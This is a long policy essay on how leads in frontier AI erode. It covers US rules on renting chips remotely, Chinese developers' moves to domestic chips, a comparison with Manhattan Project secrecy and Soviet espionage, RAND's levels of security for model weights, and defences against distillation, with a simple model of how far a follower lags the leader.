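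The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold is equivalent to

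$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989\times16}\approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

That is enough for many experiments but too little for a leading model. At 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s do about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations each, would take those chips just over two years. With 8-bit operations, which H100s do twice as fast, each run would still take about a year.

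A customer might try to rent a few hundred chips in each of several places. The rule counts data centres that share work across a network as one, which makes it hard to combine them for a large training run. Separate sites could still run separate experiments or serve users. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed. Officials may struggle to check that a company renting chips for recommendations isn't using them to train a language model.

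Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Some may end this service sooner, because the bureau claims its October 2023 rule already banned these rentals. The National Law Review notes that the older rule covered chips "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly mention selling computing time.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has authority over such services. The bureau had advised that export rules didn't cover the sale of computing capacity, and had supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers. But a legal challenge would be difficult because the export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review.

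Enforcement may matter more than the legal argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which wrote it and directed the bureau to issue it. The Commerce Department, which has to enforce the restrictions, had resisted them for some time, according to CNN reporting relayed by Asianet Newsable's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations*. The department had also been reluctant to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

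### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Companies reacted before any licence decisions were made. Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Bloomberg found that the region now has more computing capacity than it can rent out, according to Tom's Hardware.

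Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but late that month it instead released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many. Tom's Hardware attributes GLM-5.5's delay to reduced access to chips. However, a source in the Reuters report it relies on said that American defences against distillation had already delayed the model, and that the chip rule could now push the release from the end of the year into early 2027 or later. The missed date is also weak evidence of the rule's effect because the rule only took effect on 19 November.

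Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model every six months, but someone familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas capacity. In that case, Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027. If each new model came as close to the frontier as before, releasing one every 12 months would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Smaller updates between major releases would reduce the added lag. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe, where the rule still applies, though a provider there may be able to get a licence.

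The largest Chinese companies have more options. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, and that Tencent may move as much as half. Alibaba and ByteDance also design their own chips. The rule may therefore widen the gap between China's richest developers and its start-ups, as well as the gap between China and the United States.

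But Chinese chipmakers can't meet the demand they already have. Mint's *China's AI race* reports that TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and moved them to older processes, and that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, faces restrictions on expanding its output. The November rule makes it even harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories by limiting how a manufacturer can show that a chip isn't restricted.

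### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

DeepSeek is trying to do without Nvidia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's report that DeepSeek will train its next major model on Huawei chips, which it has so far used mainly to run finished models. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the training would take place in 2027, with the Ascend 950 series as the core hardware.

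Training a model is harder on the hardware than running one. Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, so a slow connection or a single failure can hold up all of them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia.

Huawei and DeepSeek are working more closely this time. Huawei's engineers have spent time in DeepSeek's offices, and its next chips will reflect DeepSeek's advice on how to divide calculations and move data between processors, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek工程師參與華為晶片設計 訓練環節徹底「去輝達化」*. Huawei also plans to reserve most of its Ascend 960DT chips, due in early 2027, for DeepSeek. That would help DeepSeek but leave fewer chips for Zhipu and Moonshot.

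DeepSeek also has to replace the parts of CUDA that it uses. On 30 September it released calculation routines for the Ascend 950. TileLang, a programming tool for writing such routines for several makers' chips, added support for the series the same day. Exame cautions that DeepSeek measured the performance of its communication software on a hand-tuned experimental system, so the results don't show how well Ascend chips would train a whole model.

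The hardware is still far behind. Tom's Hardware compares the Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200:

| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second, running models | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 50 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4 | 19.2 to 22 |

By the first measure, Huawei would need 25 chips to match one of Nvidia's, and more in practice, because chips must communicate more when the work is split between more of them. Even so, Huawei had 28% of China's AI chip market in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC quoted by 聯合新聞網, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 34%.

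### Who could close the channel

Nvidia could in theory sell to only one developer, but that developer would have to compensate it for the lost sales. If the others would have spent $200 billion a year on chips, and Nvidia keeps about 75% of each sale after production costs, the favoured buyer would have to pay Nvidia $150 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026. In a severe shortage the compensation would be lower, because Nvidia could sell as many chips to one customer as to many, but it would then depend entirely on that customer.

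Antitrust law would be another obstacle. An American supplier acting alone can usually refuse a customer, but a contract that shuts out the buyer's competitors is legally riskier. Courts look at how much of the market such a contract closes off and tend to worry once that share reaches 30 or 40%, which is well below Nvidia's market share.

The law can be slow, though. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for offering computer makers rebates if they bought nearly all their processors from it. Intel had begun the practice in 2002, and a court annulled the fine in 2022. A developer that got exclusive chips for even one year could gain its lead long before a final judgment.

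A rich developer could more easily buy a large share of a scarce part, as OpenAI's memory letters suggest. A developer can generally buy supplies for its own use lawfully, even if competitors then run short. It is more likely to break the law if it buys them only to keep them from competitors, but a plaintiff would have to prove that purpose when every developer claims to need more compute.

Governments can act faster, and antitrust law doesn't restrict them. The November rule came into force in three days and immediately changed where Nvidia shipped its servers. But export controls protect American developers only from foreign competitors, so they don't protect OpenAI's lead over Anthropic. To favour one American company over another, the US government would need a different power, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets it prioritise chosen orders.

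Export controls also send Nvidia's lost sales to its Chinese competitors. If Tencent moves half its 2027 budget to them, they gain about $2 billion from that alone. They can't quickly turn the money into more chips while they lack EUV machines and enough high-bandwidth memory, so the controls should hurt Chinese developers most in the first few years. Epoch AI likewise thinks the overall gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less certain after that, because the chance that China catches up in chipmaking grows with time.

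## Whether government secrecy could hold a lead, tested against the atomic bomb

A government that wanted to stop leaks altogether could run the leading research itself, in secret, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project began in 1942 and built the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The American monopoly lasted four years, far less than the general in charge of the project had expected. It ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Britain tested its own bomb on 3 October 1952.

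### How the Manhattan Project kept its secrets

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, relied mainly on compartmentalisation, telling people only what they needed to know for their jobs. Most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima. Investigators checked recruits' backgrounds and politics. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. From 1943, the government also asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy.

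There is no sign that Germany or Japan learned anything useful from spies inside the project, but the Soviet Union, an ally at the time, learned a great deal. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015) that security officers at Los Alamos tapped phones and opened letters but caught no spies.

Historians have identified at least four Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain and came to Los Alamos with a group of British scientists. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, decided to pass secrets to the Soviet Union when he was 19. David Greenglass was an army machinist. The fourth, Oscar Seborer, remained unknown for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

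Compartmentalisation was weakest at Los Alamos, where the most sensitive design work took place. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had persuaded Groves to let scientists there discuss their work across groups, because he thought they would solve problems faster. Vetting also failed when the Americans accepted Britain's clearance of Fuchs, who had been active in the German Communist Party. Sharing with an ally also gave Moscow a second route to the project's secrets. The historian John Earl Haynes told Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history archive, that for a couple of years Moscow's main source on the project was in Britain.

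### What reached Moscow

In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a British government report concluding that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, recounts in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that Moscow did nothing with the report for about a year. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. The physicist Igor Kurchatov, who was about to take charge of the Soviet project, read the report in late 1942 and recognised that very good physicists had written it.

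Fuchs's information from Los Alamos was more specific. He reported that plutonium atoms tend to split spontaneously, which Soviet scientists hadn't discovered because they had no plutonium to test. The spontaneous splitting would start the reaction too early in the simplest kind of plutonium bomb, which fires one piece of metal into another, so that design was ruled out. Fuchs also described the solution, called implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Kurchatov and his chief designer, Yulii Khariton, were under pressure to finish quickly and copied the American design.

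Spies sent the Soviet Union thousands of pages of material. *Notes on Dark Sun*, about Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a 1944 letter in which the Soviet physicist Kurchatov mentions a new batch of about 3,000 pages. After the war, another Soviet physicist found about 10,000 pages in the secret police's safes.

The United States also gave away information deliberately. Six days after Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, which described the main ways of producing uranium and plutonium for a bomb but left out implosion. Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb would work, and some American scientists argued in the late 1940s that this had been the only real secret. Generals like Groves thought there were many more, such as the industrial techniques needed to run a plant, and that keeping them would at least delay a rival's bomb and make it more expensive.

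### How long forecasters gave the monopoly

*How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) collects the predictions Americans made between 1945 and 1949 about when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the predictions made by the CIA and its predecessor.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 1951 |
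| November 1945 | General Groves | 1960 to 1965, "more likely the latter" |
| December 1945 | Arthur Vandenberg, senator | Perhaps 1947 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1951 |
| October 1946 | The CIA's forerunner | 1950 to 1953 |
| 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| 24 August 1949 | The CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

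The Soviet test came five days after the last of these forecasts. Only Vandenberg had guessed too early, and within six months he had changed his estimate to five years.

Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates of the time the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. He didn't know that uranium is fairly common, because before the war hardly anyone had looked for it.

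CIA analysts made the same mistake even when they had good evidence against it. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. All American factories together made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts decided that production on that scale was impossible because prewar geological surveys had shown too little ore in the Soviet Union.

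They also assumed that Western export controls were holding the programme back. Governments that rely on a bottleneck in a rival's supplies today, such as advanced chips, could overestimate their lead in the same way.

### What set the pace

A shortage of uranium did slow the Soviet project, though less than Groves hoped. Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters* says that in June 1941 the Soviet Union had no significant uranium mining and had found no promising deposits. Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet leadership still didn't know where its uranium would come from. Geologists found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany only in 1946.

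Stalin made the bomb his top priority two weeks after Hiroshima and spent whatever it took. By 1951 the programme involved over 600,000 people. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, more than 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union, over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 in the laboratories and plants. Gordin argues that Groves had judged the wrecked Soviet economy accurately but hadn't allowed for a dictator who could force it to serve one project.

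Even so, the Soviet bomb came later than 1947, the date Kurchatov had first promised. Problems with plutonium production shut down the first production reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants made no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

Estimates of how much time the spies saved are rough. According to a 1995 Carnegie Corporation profile, Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved the Soviet Union months or even years. A Federation of American Scientists article puts the figure at about two years "according to some estimates". Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to quantify, because Soviet scientists didn't fully trust the stolen information and redid the work themselves. He adds that making the uranium or plutonium is most of the work of building a bomb, and the Soviets had to figure out most of that for themselves.

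Two years is probably near the top of the plausible range for the time espionage saved. A bomb design saves time only if the plutonium is ready, and Soviet plutonium was late. Kurchatov thought the 100 tons of uranium oxide Khariton's team found in Germany saved a year on the first experimental reactor, so that one lucky find may have saved as much time as a large part of the espionage.

If the spies saved the Soviet Union one to two years, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six. The imperfect secrecy the United States achieved must also have lengthened it, but nobody can say by how much.

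Britain's experience also suggests that building a bomb took more than know-how. In August 1946 Congress ended the sharing of atomic secrets, even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. In January 1947 Britain decided to make its own. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Fuchs helped until his arrest in 1950. Britain also had a share of the Congolese ore.

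Britain still took five years and nine months from that decision to the test, while the Soviet crash programme took four years. Britain started with people who had worked on the American bomb, but it put far less labour and money into the project than the Soviet Union did. The American law may have delayed the British bomb, but it could not take back what Penney and his colleagues had already learned.

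### Why the monopoly wasn't decisive

The four-year American lead was not decisive, since the United States neither stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb nor made it give way on most of what it wanted. One reason is that the United States had few bombs: nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 an American military committee estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but wouldn't by itself make it surrender. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe.

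American leaders also had little wish to start another war. They were sending their soldiers home, and according to the FAS article, the West was not inclined to use its advantage for risky expansion, let alone a preventive attack. Some people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, did argue for striking first, but those who believed Groves's forecast would have seen no reason to hurry.

James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped to use the bomb for political pressure. Holloway says that Stalin expected this and refused to look intimidated so that Byrnes would gain nothing from it. Stalin didn't believe that the United States would attack soon, and in 1948 he blockaded West Berlin even though he had no bomb. Soviet officials also made it unclear whether they had one. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the secret of the bomb had long ceased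 to be a secret.

An AI lead could be more useful than the atomic lead was if the leader's systems quickly produced better weapons or did research that widened the lead. But the leader would still need time to build those weapons and the will to use them, which the United States mostly lacked in 1948.

### How AI differs from the bomb

In 1945 one government controlled all the technology for the atomic bomb. Today several American companies have AI models within weeks or months of each other, and Chinese developers are usually less than a year behind. A secret American project would first have to bring rival companies together, and its competitors abroad would already know most of the methods.

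Nobody sold access to atomic bombs, whereas AI developers earn money by letting people use their models. Any customer could distil a model by training another one on its outputs. RAND, an American research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that selling access requires keeping a model constantly online, which limits how well its owner can isolate it. A project could stop selling its best model, but the government would then have to pay for it.

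Stealing a model would also give a rival more than stealing the bomb's design did. Fuchs told the Soviet Union how to build a bomb, but it still needed years of mining and construction. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product. RAND cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimated cost, at the time of its report, of less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens. The thief would need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer used to train it.

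The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes in compressed form. A thief could copy that in about 31 hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second, but would need 130 days if the owner limited outgoing data to 1 megabit a second. Size doesn't protect an idea for a better training method, since someone can explain it in a conversation.

The comparison with the bomb holds best for physical plant, because frontier AI depends on chips much as the bomb depended on uranium. The chip bottleneck may last longer, since the Soviet Union found uranium once it looked for it, but China would have to build or buy the machines that print advanced chips. However, the American government controlled its uranium plants completely, whereas AI data centres depend on foreign suppliers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project built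 with existing parts could contain hidden Chinese devices for surveillance or sabotage, and that replacing those suppliers would take years.

Both technologies have also relied on foreign-born scientists. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe were refugees from Europe, and a large share of today's top AI researchers studied in China. A ban on foreigners would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, but it would also have excluded Fermi and Bethe, and it would not have stopped the American-born spies Hall, Greenglass and Seborer.

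Excluding people can also strengthen a rival. In 1950 the American government took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile development.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a state project

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that made the best-known case for a secure government project. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that China could stay competitive by stealing American companies' model weights and "algorithmic secrets", or methods for training better models.

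Aschenbrenner thought stolen weights would matter most in the future. If China stole a model that could do AI research just as such models began to speed up progress, it could use the model to speed up its own research, and the American lead would vanish. He thought methods needed protection sooner, because companies were already developing the ones that future systems would depend on. He estimated that keeping them secret could be worth having 10 to 100 times as much compute, while chip export controls raised Chinese developers' costs perhaps threefold.

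He thought companies could protect themselves against ordinary industrial spying. Only dozens of people at each company might need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour. But he argued that only a government could stop a foreign intelligence service that made AI its top priority. A government could vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centres like military bases.

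In *The Project*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as a joint venture between the state, AI companies and cloud providers. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He also argued that private executives should not control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make the systems safe.

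Aschenbrenner accepted that security would slow research, but he argued that American progress at 90% of its normal speed was better for the country than progress that rivals immediately stole. That comparison makes the choice look easier than it is, because followers obtain only part of the leader's progress now and would still obtain some of it under a secret project.

The leader–follower equation gives a rough sense of the trade. In the earlier example, the leader gains 1 unit a month, the follower's own research yields 0.2, and the gap settles at 6 units. If secrecy halved the diffusion rate and slowed the leader by 10%, the gap would grow to 10.5 units. If it slowed the leader by 40%, the gap would be

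$$G^* = \frac{0.6-0.2}{0.067} \approx 6$$

and the secrecy would have gained nothing on this measure. So the case for a secret project depends heavily on how much it would slow its own researchers. A project that merged several companies would also have more compute than any of them, which could offset some of the slowdown.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, about how to protect weights. It defined five security levels by the strongest attackers that each should be able to stop:

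- *Level 1:* amateurs
- *Level 2:* professional criminals looking for easy targets
- *Level 3:* organised cybercrime groups and disloyal employees
- *Level 4:* routine operations by leading states' hackers
- *Level 5:* the same hackers when the target is their government's top priority

The Soviet effort against the Manhattan Project was closest to the last of these, though it relied on volunteers more than on technical skill.

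Level 5 remains a goal. A draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out requirements for data centres that could plausibly meet it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, proposes a national effort to reach it. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the RAND report concluded that protection against the attackers Level 5 is meant to stop might be impossible without government help.

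Companies have taken smaller steps. In May 2025 Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. It said this standard of protection wasn't designed to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

The public record doesn't show how much spies have taken from AI companies. The investor Marc Andreessen has said he assumes China gets nightly downloads of American AI research, but he offered no evidence. The best-documented theft, by the Google engineer Linwei Ding, involved chips and data-centre software. In 2023 a hacker read employees' discussions of new technology on an internal OpenAI forum, though the company believed he was acting alone. RAND counted one or arguably two cases by 2024 in which the weights of a leading model had leaked irreversibly. In both cases, people outside the developer had been given copies and leaked them. Meta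 had sent LLaMA to researchers, and a customer's employee released a Mistral model.

Methods are harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal methods and proposes a separate scale of five security levels for protecting them. It makes compartmentalisation central, as Groves did. The first two levels mostly extend what well-run companies already do. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication, and some measures might take years to prepare.

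Such rules could seriously damage research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to stop states would greatly slow work on both capabilities and safety. Los Alamos faced the same problem, and Oppenheimer chose open discussion among its scientists.

### What the American government has done

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. A year later, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research at the national laboratories. The mission is much more open than the Manhattan Project, to which news reports compared it. CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* reports that Japan would provide half of a $1 billion budget and that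 Japanese researchers would take part.

In 2026 the government worked more closely with the AI companies but did not take them over. Trump signed an order asking them to let officials review new models for up to 30 days before release, and CoinGeek describes these reviews as voluntary. Another order followed on 29 September, along with an accord with leading companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

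Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that security officials would become more involved. But none of these measures moved researchers to a secret site or stopped companies from selling their models.

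### The critics

Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, contends that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by researchers at the British group Forethought, objects to the project itself, arguing that merging the companies would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. Competing companies can check each other, and a government that controlled the only leading system would face fewer limits at home. Aschenbrenner answers that elections, courts and the military chain of command have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test.

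In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that rivals would intervene. If China believed that an American project was about to give the United States lasting control, it would have a strong reason to sabotage the project or attack its data centres. The project would also be harder to hide than Groves's laboratory in the New Mexico desert, because commercial satellites can photograph a data centre that uses as much power as a city. The critics' scenario requires China to take the American lead more seriously than Stalin took the bomb in 1946, which it might well do if its leaders thought the lead would be decisive.

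## Which channels could be closed, and how much lead that would buy

A leading developer controls only some of the channels through which its lead erodes. Governments, suppliers and followers control the others, and closing almost any channel has some downside for the leader.

| Channel | Who could close it, and how | Cost to the leader | What a follower could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers changing jobs | Lawmakers, by allowing stricter non-competes; employers, by paying more | Harder to hire from rivals | Train its own staff |
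| Papers and launches | Each developer, by publishing less or launching later | Fewer recruits, less outside checking, lost sales | Read other developers' papers; repeat the experiments |
| Independent discovery | Nobody; a leader can only hide that a goal is reachable | The revenue and publicity of a launch | Nothing needed |
| Distillation | Developers, by hiding reasoning, banning accounts or ending API access; governments, by sanctions | Lost revenue, blocked customers | Train on final answers; distil a less protected model |
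| Open weights | The developers that release them, or their governments | Loss of free models to study | Keep using old downloads; train its own base model |
| Chips and cloud computing | Governments, by export controls | Higher costs if suppliers lose sales | Buy domestic chips; smuggle; rent in small amounts |
| Theft | Developers and governments, by tighter security | Slower research | Use the legal channels |

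Closing a channel selectively can do less harm than closing it completely. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that developers publish more about the general science of AI progress. They argue that most leading companies in the United States and China already understand the industry's technical metrics, so publishing them would hardly help a rival. They would have developers withhold some details of new breakthroughs, especially details that foreign companies don't know.

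Distillation is the channel that a leading developer can narrow fastest on its own. Anthropic says it achieved a 90 to 99% cut in the reasoning that distillers extracted, without any new law. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, OpenAI reports that testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%.

These defences still leave rivals plenty to use. ChinaTalk points out that when a developer runs Claude as a coding agent, the commands that edit files and run tests remain visible. A distiller can record them, keep the sessions that produced working code, and train on those without seeing any reasoning. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

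A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use, The Business Times reported. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

Fedasiuk argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) that a ban on distillation is technically unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) also questions whether technical defences will be enough, arguing that followers will probably still have good reasons to try distillation even if the defences make it much more expensive or the resulting models much worse.

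### What a lower diffusion rate would buy

The leader–follower equation gives a rough value for a partial closure. Take the earlier example of a follower that is six months behind and whose own research supplies 20% of its speed. Halving the diffusion rate immediately cuts the follower's speed from 1 unit a month to 0.6. As it falls further behind, it has more to borrow, so it gradually speeds up until it keeps pace again at a lag of 12 months. After $t$ months, the lag is

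$$L(t) = 12 - 6e^{-d't}$$

where $d'$ is the new, halved diffusion rate. In this case it is 0.067 per month. If the follower's own research supplies 80% of its speed, it is only 0.017.

| Share of the follower's speed from its own research | Lag after a year, diffusion halved | Long-run lag, diffusion halved | Lag after a year, all diffusion stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.3 months | 12 months | 15.6 months |
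| 50% | 8.4 months | 12 months | 12.0 months |
| 80% | 7.1 months | 12 months | 8.4 months |

These lags are calculated and do not appear in any published study. The calculation assumes that the leader's speed and the follower's own research stay constant. Halving the diffusion rate always doubles the lag eventually, but the lag takes much longer to double if the follower does most of its own research.

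The lead gained therefore depends on how much of their progress followers borrow, which nobody has measured. Closing every channel for a year would add almost ten months to the lead if followers borrow most of their progress, but less than two and a half months if they do most of the work themselves.

Followers would also look for replacements for the closed channels. If the follower in the first row makes up half of what it loses, its diffusion rate falls by only a quarter, and its lag after a year is 7.4 months instead of 9.3.

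In Gan's full model, where research accelerates, halving the diffusion rate raises catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's research speed by 25%, as a stand-in for chip restrictions, raises it to 13.5 months. These cuts differ in size, so the results don't show that secrecy works better than chip restrictions. In the simpler equation, a 10% cut to either the diffusion rate or the follower's research speed adds about 0.6 months. Gan doesn't model what either cut would cost or whether it is feasible.

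### Where the published estimates come from

Saif Khan, a former American official who worked on export controls, estimates that China's lag could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times reports his estimate alongside a current lag of three to six months, which would imply a lag of roughly six to twelve months without distillation. It doesn't explain his method. Khan runs the Center for Technology and Statecraft, which is affiliated with the Institute for Progress (IFP), according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, so his estimate probably rests on IFP's work.

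According to ChinaTalk, IFP calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has scaled with compute, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP then used limited evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1, to estimate that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about half of that lead, or 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months matches the current lag reported in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

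IFP's estimate can be converted into compute. If every doubling of the compute advantage adds the same number of months, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings worth 3.25 months each, so recovering 6.5 months is like having four times as much compute. This fits Epoch AI's rough estimate that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates draw on the R1 experiments.

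The 13 months also depends heavily on the compute ratio. The AI Futures Project has used a fivefold American advantage, which compares the two countries' total compute and not just that of their top developers. At 3.25 months per doubling, that ratio would produce a lead of 7.5 months. Distillation and all the other channels together could then have erased only about a month of the lead.

IFP's calculation barely accounts for other kinds of borrowing. ChinaTalk prefers the cycling term "drafting", because distillation is only one way to benefit from following a leader. For example, frontier developers pay high prices for new data sets and reinforcement learning tasks, and suppliers often sell the same material more widely and cheaply months later. If followers save a lot in such ways, their lag without any borrowing would be longer than 13 months.

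A lag can grow by at most one month per month, so even if every Chinese developer stopped work, the lag would take six and a half months to grow from 6.5 months to 13.

The nine-month figure reported in November 2026 is less well supported. Tom's Hardware starts with a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind, but gives no source or method for the increase to nine. In the equation, halving the diffusion rate would lengthen a six-month lag to nine in about ten months if the follower did a fifth of its own research, and in three and a half years if it did four-fifths. Nine months is therefore a plausible forecast for late 2027 rather than a measured lag.

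Epoch AI asked a broader question: can developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute make up for it by using theirs better? It considered three ways to do so:

- *Invent better methods.* A shortage of compute encourages developers to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. But companies with more compute can run more experiments, and they produced the Transformer and reasoning models. Some inventions, including the Transformer, also save more compute in larger training runs.
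- *Copy the leaders' methods.* This helps, but the leaders can copy back.
- *Distil the leaders' models.* This probably narrows the gap several-fold, though not tenfold.

Epoch AI concluded that all three together probably don't make up for a tenfold gap. It called its evidence pretty limited and said a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that conclusion.

That conclusion is consistent with a lag of only six or seven months, because a follower can stay fairly close without making up for its lack of compute. It suggests that leaders are ahead mainly because they have more compute. In that case, perfect secrecy wouldn't protect an American lead for long if Chinese developers obtained as many chips.

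### The natural experiment of late 2026

Two channels narrowed in late 2026. Anthropic's tighter limits on reusing Claude's reasoning applied to accounts created from 31 August, and the American rule on renting chips took effect on 19 November. These changes should make it possible to see how much Chinese developers had depended on American models and chips.

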